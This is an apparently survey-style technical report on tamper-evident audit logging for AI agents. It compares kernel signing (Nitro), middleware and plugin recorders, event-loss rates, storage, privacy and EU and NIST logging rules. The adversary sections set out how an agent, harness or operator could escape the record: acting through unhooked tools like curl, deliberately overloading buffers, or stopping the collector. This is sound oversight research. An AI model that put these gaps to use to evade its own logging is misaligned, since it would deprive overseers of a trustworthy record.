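*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a Linux logging system whose eBPF programs write and sign entries inside the kernel. It monitors 68 system calls, including those that start programs, open files and make network connections. Of the three systems described here, it is the only one whose entries do not come from the agent's own software.

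With an ordinary eBPF collector, an intruder who gains full control could change events still queued for the program that stores them. Nitro signs each event before it enters the queue and replaces the key at once:

```
tag       = tag XOR MAC( key, entry )
new key   = F( state, 1 )
new state = F( state, 0 )
```

`F` is a keyed one-way function, `state` is a second secret, and XOR combines two strings of bits into one of the same length. A single 64-bit tag therefore covers every entry so far. A mismatch in this tag alone would show only that something in the log had changed. Nitro therefore saves an encrypted copy of the tag from time to time, and the last copy that matches the auditor's calculation marks the end of the intact part. The encryption stops an intruder from using a saved tag to pass off a shortened log as complete.

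Each processor core has its own key, state and tag, so the cores do not have to wait for each other. The 36-core test machine kept about 1.2 KB of keys and states in memory. An earlier system that signed events in the kernel kept 3.2 MB, which gave an attacker more secret data to try to extract.

Zhao and colleagues put Nitro under heavy load in seven tests and repeated each one 30 times. They measured how much log data each system lost:

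| System | Signs entries | Log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2, an earlier signing system | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit, a fast eBPF logger | No | 0% to 4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's signing method added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

The third row shows that adding signatures to an existing collector can make it lose much more data. An organisation that plans to sign events from a tool like Tetragon or Falco should therefore test the combination under load first. Compiling the Linux kernel caused the lowest loss in every row, and it is probably closer to a coding agent's work than the other tests, such as simulating a mail server.

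Nitro was also more efficient than the systems it was compared with, by 10 to 25 times under heavy load and 2 to 10 times with ordinary applications such as a web browser.

If even one event is lost to a full buffer after Nitro signs it, the log will presumably fail its check, just as if somebody had deleted the entry. The auditor would need a count of lost events to distinguish overload from tampering.

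In two simulated attacks, each repeated 20 times, Nitro detected every altered log and correctly identified the entries that had not changed. But in these tests, the researchers saved an encrypted tag after every entry. In normal use, Nitro saves tags only occasionally, so an auditor could not locate a change as precisely.

A variant called Nitro-R drops repeated events before signing them. It removed 88% of entries in the heavy tests and 50% in the ordinary ones. Even an unaltered Nitro-R log can therefore omit a write that repeats an identical one made less than a second earlier. The researchers recommend the original version where integrity matters most, which would include most audits.

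Nitro runs only on Linux. The researchers think a Windows version is practical, but eBPF for Windows offers fewer events to record. A Windows collector that relies on ETW could sign events only after ETW delivers them, so events still in ETW's buffers would be unsigned.

### Agent Flight Recorder: middleware writes the entries

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared anchoring methods for Agent Flight Recorder, a system that intercepts tool calls in software placed between the agent and its tools. Each entry records the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent had read, the software versions and any delegation from another agent. This covers much of what an auditor needs from an authorisation record, but the entries come from the same layer as the harness, so an action that bypasses this layer leaves no entry. The paper explicitly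 excludes completeness from its goals.

The recorder chains the entries and groups them into batches, or epochs, of 100 in the main tests. It builds a tree over each batch and links the batches:

```
R(t) = H( M(t) || R(t-1) )
```

`M(t)` is the root of the batch's tree, and `R(t)` is the anchored value. If somebody removes an entire batch, the next anchored value no longer matches. The recorder can encrypt each entry's contents under a separate key, so an operator can disclose some entries to an auditor without revealing the rest.

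The researchers altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and checked which layers detected the change:

| Change | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a different version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the final entry, which is the most important one in disputes, because no later hash covered it. Two versions of a log can also each be internally consistent, so an auditor needs an outside anchor to tell which one the operator committed to first.

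These percentages show that the checks work as designed, but they are little evidence that the checks would catch a capable adversary. The tree's results depend on the stored hashes being intact, and someone who controls the machine might replace them. According to the paper, detecting that a log was cut short after a break-in requires a copy stored elsewhere.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain text log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Preparing an anchor took about 30 milliseconds, but the recorder could do this in the background. Most of the test events were synthetic. The researchers replayed only five real agent runs, with 38 events in total, and these showed a similar pattern of overhead.

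The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, one of which was relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant match. The researchers wrote both the queries and the incidents, so the test demonstrates the search but doesn't measure how much time it would save an investigator.

### OpenClaw PRISM: a plugin writes the entries

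*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for OpenClaw, software that connects an agent to its users and tools. PRISM mainly blocks dangerous actions, but it also keeps an audit log with chained hashes, MACs and periodic anchors. A plugin inside OpenClaw's process observes the agent's messages and tool calls and records the security events.

PRISM's log is well sealed, but it is still a harness record, like any log built from hooks. Since the plugin runs inside OpenClaw's process, a compromised process could presumably use the plugin's key. Li places compromise of the whole machine out of scope and assumes that the OpenClaw process keeps a basic level of integrity. The paper accurately describes the result as "tamper-evident behavior, not tamper-proof storage".

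Checking a synthetic log of 200 entries took an average of 2.9 milliseconds, or 5.3 milliseconds when the check included the anchors placed every ten entries. These times suggest that an auditor could check a session's log almost instantly, but they do not show how many altered logs the check would catch.

PRISM keeps enforcing its rules if part of the audit system fails, which is sensible for a security tool because a full disk should not switch off protection. But an action can then go ahead without a lasting entry, so an organisation that needs a complete log might prefer to stop the agent until logging works again.

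### Whether kernel tracing is tamper-proof

Kernel tracing is "tamper-proof", as Zheng and colleagues claim for AgentSight, only if the agent has no administrator rights and both the kernel and the collector are sound. Nitro similarly assumes that nobody can read the kernel's secrets before gaining full control, that overwritten keys are unrecoverable, and that the kernel has time to sign the events of an attack before the attacker gains full control.

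The claim fails when these conditions do. An adversary with kernel privileges defeats local tracing.

Zhao and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for systems that use special hardware to prevent changes, and call a system "tamper-evident" if it can only reveal them. By their account, established eBPF tools such as Tetragon, Tracee and Falco are not even tamper-evident, because they do not sign events as they occur. An organisation that uses one of these tools has to add its own protection.

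Hardware can add further protection. HardLog sends important system calls to a separate small computer as they happen. NoDrop uses a feature of Intel processors to isolate the memory that holds the log. It loses no events, but its overhead was on average more than ten times Nitro's. Even a separate device stores only what the kernel sends it, which can include false entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a different use of hardware for future work, in which the software that handles tool calls would run in a protected part of the processor. The hardware would produce a signed statement of exactly which program was running, and an outsider could compare that statement with a published version of the program. This would make it harder for an operator to replace the recorder without anyone noticing, although the hardware's keys could still be stolen.

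### Which arrangement binds which adversary

The right protection depends on whom the auditor distrusts.

| Adversary | Arrangement that binds it | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A collector under another account, with no administrator rights for the agent | Act in ways the collector does not record |
| Harness | The same collector, with signing keys the harness cannot read | Write a false harness record, which comparison may expose |
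| Local administrator | Evolving keys, and copies sent at once to a machine someone else runs | Stop the trace or falsify later entries |
| Operator | Anchors and copies held by an outside party, and a first key the operator never has | Choose what to record, or supply false events from the start |

**The agent** is the easiest to restrict because it needs no access to the log. Running it under a separate account is enough to stop it from editing entries. Hash chains and timestamps add little unless the agent obtains more privileges than intended.

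**The harness** also needs to be separate from whatever seals the log. If the harness or a plugin inside it adds the seal, a faulty or compromised harness can still seal false records. Agent Flight Recorder and PRISM are therefore more useful against later changes to a log than against a harness that is already faulty or compromised.

A local administrator may be the developer whose computer runs the agent. Copying entries to another machine can protect those recorded before that person interferes, but not later ones. The receiving machine should therefore raise an alarm when entries stop arriving. Regular "still running" entries would help distinguish an idle agent from a stopped collector.

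**The operator** is the hardest party to constrain. Surapani and colleagues define it as the organisation that configures the agent, selects its tools, sets its policies and provides its credentials. It usually also owns the machine, so it can control both the kernel and the collector. If an auditor supplies the first key directly to the signing component and holds the anchors and copies, the operator cannot revise the log later without detection. But an operator with full control of the machine could read that key before the first entry is written, or feed the collector fabricated events.

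An auditor can check part of such a log against records that others hold, such as the model provider's copies, but those records do not cover work that stayed on the operator's machine. To check that work, an auditor who distrusts the operator would have to run the agent on a machine that somebody else controls.

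## What system tracing misses and what it costs

Sealing a log protects the entries the collector wrote, but an auditor often has to decide whether a missing entry means that nothing happened. Suppose a customer asks whether an agent sent data to an outside server on Tuesday, and the trace contains no such connection. The auditor can answer "no" only if they know that the collector was recording connections from all the agent's processes and lost no events that day.

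Coverage depends on the collector's design and settings. Cui and colleagues state that Agent-Warden records only the starts and ends of processes and successful operations on regular files. If its trace shows no network connections, that is not evidence that the agent made none. The trace also can't show that an agent never tried to open a password file, because Agent-Warden doesn't record failed attempts. Every audit log should come with a similar statement of the machines, accounts, kinds of events and hours it covers.

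### Effects outside the trace

Many tools take effect outside the agent's machine. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools take actions, which may affect web services, databases, browsers or a company's workflow systems. A local trace contains little about any of these.

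| Effect | What the local trace usually contains | Record that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| An action on a remote service, such as deleting a customer's account | A connection to the service's address | The service's own log |
| Work by a tool server on another machine | A connection to that machine | A trace on that machine, or a proxy in front of the tool server |
| A calculation inside one process | The program's start and exit, and the files it used | Saved copies of the script and its input |
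| A click in a browser or desktop program | The program's usual files and connections | The website's log, or screenshots taken outside the harness |
| The text of files and outputs | File names and sizes | File copies or hashes, and the logged model traffic |

The remote service's log is usually the best evidence of what happened there, since an encrypted request to delete an account can look just like a request to read it in a system trace. But the service may identify the requester only by account, so the agent needs its own credentials, or the auditor can't distinguish its requests from the developer's.

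A proxy in front of a tool server can record each request and reply, but *Agentic process evidence* points out that a proxy, like a hook, records only the calls that reach it. If the agent contacted the same service with `curl`, the proxy would have no entry, but the kernel trace would show `curl` starting and connecting.

For agents that use a graphical interface, Shah and Kathrotia propose recording a hash of each screenshot along with the screen regions that the software identified. The hash can confirm that a saved screenshot is unaltered, but somebody still has to save it. In their design, the harness writes this record, so an auditor who doubts the harness would want another component to capture the screen.

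### How collectors lose events

A collector can also lose events that it was supposed to record. Programs produce events at one speed and the collector reads them at another, so a buffer holds the difference. If events keep arriving faster than the collector can read them, the buffer eventually fills:

```
seconds until full = buffer size / (bytes arriving per second - bytes read per second)
```

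A 16 MB buffer holds about 91,000 records of 175 bytes. If programs produce 200,000 records a second and the collector reads 150,000, the buffer fills in less than two seconds. Doubling its size would delay that by less than two seconds. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich) reports that a larger buffer reduced losses in short tests but not in longer ones.

When buffers fill up, the collector determines which events are lost. ETW and eBPF ring buffers drop new events, while collectors based on ftrace, an older Linux tracing facility, silently overwrite the oldest ones. *WOOTdroid* (2026), which presents a tracer for Android, warns that losing a single connection event can break the chain between a suspicious file and the place it was sent.

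Linux Audit, Linux's built-in logging system, puts its records in a queue that separate programs empty. *Ellipsis* (2022) explains that this queue can overflow because those programs do not run in step with the system calls that fill it. The documentation for go-audit, an alternative program for reading these records, describes a related error, "no buffer space available". It suggests a larger buffer but says the best remedy is to collect less.

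Loss counters show when events have been lost. An ETW session counts the events and buffers it loses, and the collector can query those counts while the session runs. An eBPF program can keep a count in a map, adding one each time it fails to write a record to the ring buffer. The collector should save the counts in the log every few seconds, because an auditor can't query a session after it has ended.

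A counter shows how many events are missing, while sequence numbers also show where. Suppose the log goes from event 4102 at 14:03:10.2 to event 4140 at 14:03:10.9. The auditor knows that 37 events are missing from that interval and can trust the rest of the day's log. The kernel program has to assign the numbers before the events enter the buffer, or lost events will leave no gap in the sequence. Partial records also need a mark, like the flag AgentLoupe puts on shortened messages.

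Some collectors poll the list of running processes instead of receiving an event for each start. They miss any process that starts and finishes between two polls, and no counter records the omission. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) therefore traced program starts in the kernel when comparing ten agent frameworks on the same eleven coding tasks.

### How much collectors lose under load

Sekar and colleagues tested existing Linux collectors on a program that simulates a mail server. With one copy running, the research systems CamFlow and ProvBPF lost about 66% and 98%, respectively, of the file events the researchers counted. Sysdig captured everything only after the researchers slowed the program to about a third of its normal speed. Linux Audit lost nothing but made the program about eight times slower.

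On a 12-core machine, Sysdig lost over 95% of events in the worst case. On the mail-server test, Tetragon and Tracee lost about 90%, compared with 60% for Sysdig. The researchers caution that Tetragon and Tracee may not be designed to log every system call. Recording only program starts and file changes would put much less load on them.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, studied what they call a super producer, a process that generates more events than the collector can handle. They ran a script that made system calls on every core for 30 seconds and counted the lost events:

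| Collector | Lost on 1 core | Lost on 32 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 31% to 33% | 98.5% to 98.9% |
| LTTng | 0% | About 60% to 72% |
| Linux Audit | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| NoDrop, their own system | 0% | 0% |

The two studies disagree about Linux Audit, possibly because of its settings. An administrator can configure it either to make programs wait when its queue is full or to let them continue and lose the records. Most collectors have the same tradeoff between losing events and slowing programs. In a web-server test by Jiang and colleagues, a version of Sysdig that made programs wait reduced another application's performance by up to 84%.

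NoDrop avoids most of this slowdown to other programs by making each thread process its own events, so a busy program mainly slows itself. It added an average of 6.6% to applications' running time. For auditing agents, slowing the agent is usually better than losing events, because a build that takes a few seconds longer does little harm. This is less true on a machine that also runs a company's website.

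Sekar and colleagues reduced the work of passing each event to the collector. On their 12-core machine, adding a message to the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the collector took about 2.9. Their system, eAudit, groups 100 events into each message and wakes the collector once every eight messages:

```
one event at a time:  0.8 + 2.9          = 3.7 microseconds per event
in groups:            0.8/100 + 2.9/800  = about 0.01 microseconds per event
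```

With grouping, eAudit lost nothing in any of its developers' tests, including one that generated about 17 million system calls a second. But eAudit lost up to 4.9% in the later tests of Nitro, so the earlier result doesn't guarantee that it will lose nothing under other loads.

Grouping leaves more events waiting in memory, where a crash or an intruder could destroy them. eAudit therefore immediately forwards the most important events, such as program starts. On average, it had about 1,000 events waiting when all 12 cores were busy, compared with 188,000 for Sysdig.

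Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* that the systems they examined, which were designed to preserve evidence of a break-in, failed to log the vast majority of attack events. *No Provenance Left Behind* (2025) reports that nearly all modern systems of this kind can lose events.

Agents probably cause fewer lost events than these tests suggest. Hong found that the ten frameworks spent roughly 47% to 78% of their running time waiting for the model, and they do little on the machine while they wait. Sysdig also lost almost no events while the test machine compiled the Linux kernel, although Tetragon and Tracee still lost a significant share. The main risk is a burst of activity, such as a large build or many agents running tests on one server. Overload can also be deliberate, so an auditor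 should investigate any burst of lost events.

### Storage for a thousand agents

The storage an audit needs depends on four numbers:

```
bytes per day = agents × active seconds × events per second × bytes per event
```

If an organisation runs 1,000 agents for eight hours a day and each produces an average of 500 system-call events a second, together they produce 14.4 billion events a day. Record sizes vary widely between collectors, even when they store the same information. In the mail-server test, the average record took 17 bytes in eAudit, 175 in Sysdig and 850 in Linux Audit. eAudit saves space by using one byte for the type of event, shortening timestamps and storing small numbers in fewer bytes.

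The organisation could instead record only program starts and exits. *TraceLab* (2026), which analyses the use of Claude and Codex coding agents, reports an average of 16.8 seconds per tool call. In Hong's study, tools ran for roughly 22% to 43% of the time. Together, these figures suggest about one call a minute, but this is only a rough estimate because the two studies measured different agents.

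The number of programs started per tool call varies even more. Hong counted an average of 3.0 in the framework CAMEL and 117.2 in MetaGPT. The table is based on 1,000 bytes for each start or exit record, which leaves room for the full command line, and on 183 days for six months.

| What the collector keeps | Events per agent per day | Storage per day | Storage for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program starts and exits, at CAMEL's rate | 2,880 | 2.9 GB | 0.5 TB |
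| Program starts and exits, at MetaGPT's rate | About 112,500 | 113 GB | 21 TB |
| System calls, 17-byte records | 14.4 million | 245 GB | 45 TB |
| System calls, 175-byte records | 14.4 million | 2.5 TB | 461 TB |
| System calls, 850-byte records | 14.4 million | 12.2 TB | 2,240 TB |

Compression narrows these differences. At the ratios Sekar and colleagues measured on the mail-server test, the 245 GB would shrink to about 80 GB and the 2.5 TB to about 290 GB. The event rate of 500 a second is an assumption and the least certain number here, so an organisation should measure its own agents for a few days before it buys storage.

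Filtering can shrink logs more than compression can. Sekar and colleagues describe several methods, and the more careful ones remove only events that do not affect which processes and files influenced each other. One of these roughly halves the data, and a later method from Sekar's group reduces it by about another factor of four. Other methods discard whatever looks harmless. This can save a lot of space, but a mistake in the filter can remove part of the record of the incident the auditor is investigating.

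Even a careful filter can remove something an auditor needs. The LogGC method discards records of operations on temporary files that only one process used, because no other process could have received data through them. This is safe for tracing causes, but an auditor checking whether the agent ever wrote a customer's data to disk unencrypted may need those records.

Reads and writes account for most system calls, so a good compromise for many audits is to log every file open and drop the individual reads. The auditor can still tell which files the agent could have read, but not how much of each. The log should include the filtering rules, because they determine what it covers.

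### Secrets and personal data

A complete record would contain a lot of data that the organisation should protect. Commands can include passwords, environment variables often hold access keys, and the model traffic contains whatever the agent read, including customers' emails. If the agent runs under the developer's account, the trace may also cover the developer's own work.

Analysing the record can spread this information further. For example, Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe sends each assembled trace, including prompts, to a language model for a risk assessment. If another company hosts that model, the audit sends private text outside the organisation.

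Four measures can reduce the exposure. Suppose an agent runs `deploy --key K7Q2 --notify dana@example.com`:

| Measure | What the log contains | What the auditor can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The command without the key and the address | Confirm that `deploy` ran | Nobody can recover the removed text, and the filter may miss secrets |
| Keyed hashing | Codes in place of the key and the address | Tell whether two commands used the same key | The auditor cannot read the original values |
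| Encryption | The whole command, unreadable without a decryption key | Read everything, with permission | Anyone who obtains the decryption key can read it too |
| Limited retention | The whole command until a set date | Read everything until then | Full exposure before the date and no evidence after it |

The hash has to be keyed because anyone with a list of staff email addresses could otherwise hash each one and look for a match. With a keyed hash, they would also need the secret key.

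No single measure is enough for an audit. Shah and Kathrotia propose combining two, storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes and keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. This lets an auditor do most of the work without reading private text. Redaction makes sense for passwords and access keys, which an auditor almost never needs to read.

How long to keep the logs is harder to settle. Sekar and colleagues note that organisations discover many long-running intrusions only months later, so deleting everything after 30 days could destroy the evidence before anyone looks. Shah and Kathrotia add that if an agent saves something to its long-term memory, the harness must keep the conversation it came from for as long as the memory exists. Otherwise nobody could trace a later action to its source. But some personal data would stay in the store indefinitely.

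An organisation could delete the text of prompts and outputs fairly soon and keep process events, file hashes and loss counts for longer. The recorder can encrypt each entry's text under a separate key and compute the hash chain over the encrypted version. Destroying a key then makes that entry's text permanently unreadable without breaking the chain.

### What the law and standards require

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and systems that form part of regulated products, such as machinery. The rules would probably cover an agent that ranks applicants but not an ordinary coding agent.

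The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logging must provide traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places.

Article 19 requires the companies that put these systems on the market to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Other law, particularly data-protection law, can change that period. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*.

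None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the same dates for the high-risk rules as a whole.

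The three articles do not require a record independent of the harness. Article 12 requires a system that can record events, and a harness that writes its own log could meet that requirement. Article 19 is written on the assumption that the company responsible for the system may hold the logs. A technical standard could require more, but by October 2026 the EU had published only one of the standards meant to support the Act, and it covers quality management.

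In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on AI agents' identity and authorisation, in which it asked for comments on how to log agents' actions verifiably. The paper set no requirements, and NIST does not appear to have issued any specifically for agents' audit trails since.

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more useful to someone designing a collector. One control calls for an alert when logging fails, which would cover a collector that starts losing events. Another calls for storing audit records on a physically separate system from the one being audited, which would protect the log from an intruder on the agent's machine. But that control does not specify what software must write the records, so an organisation could comply by copying the harness's own log to another server.
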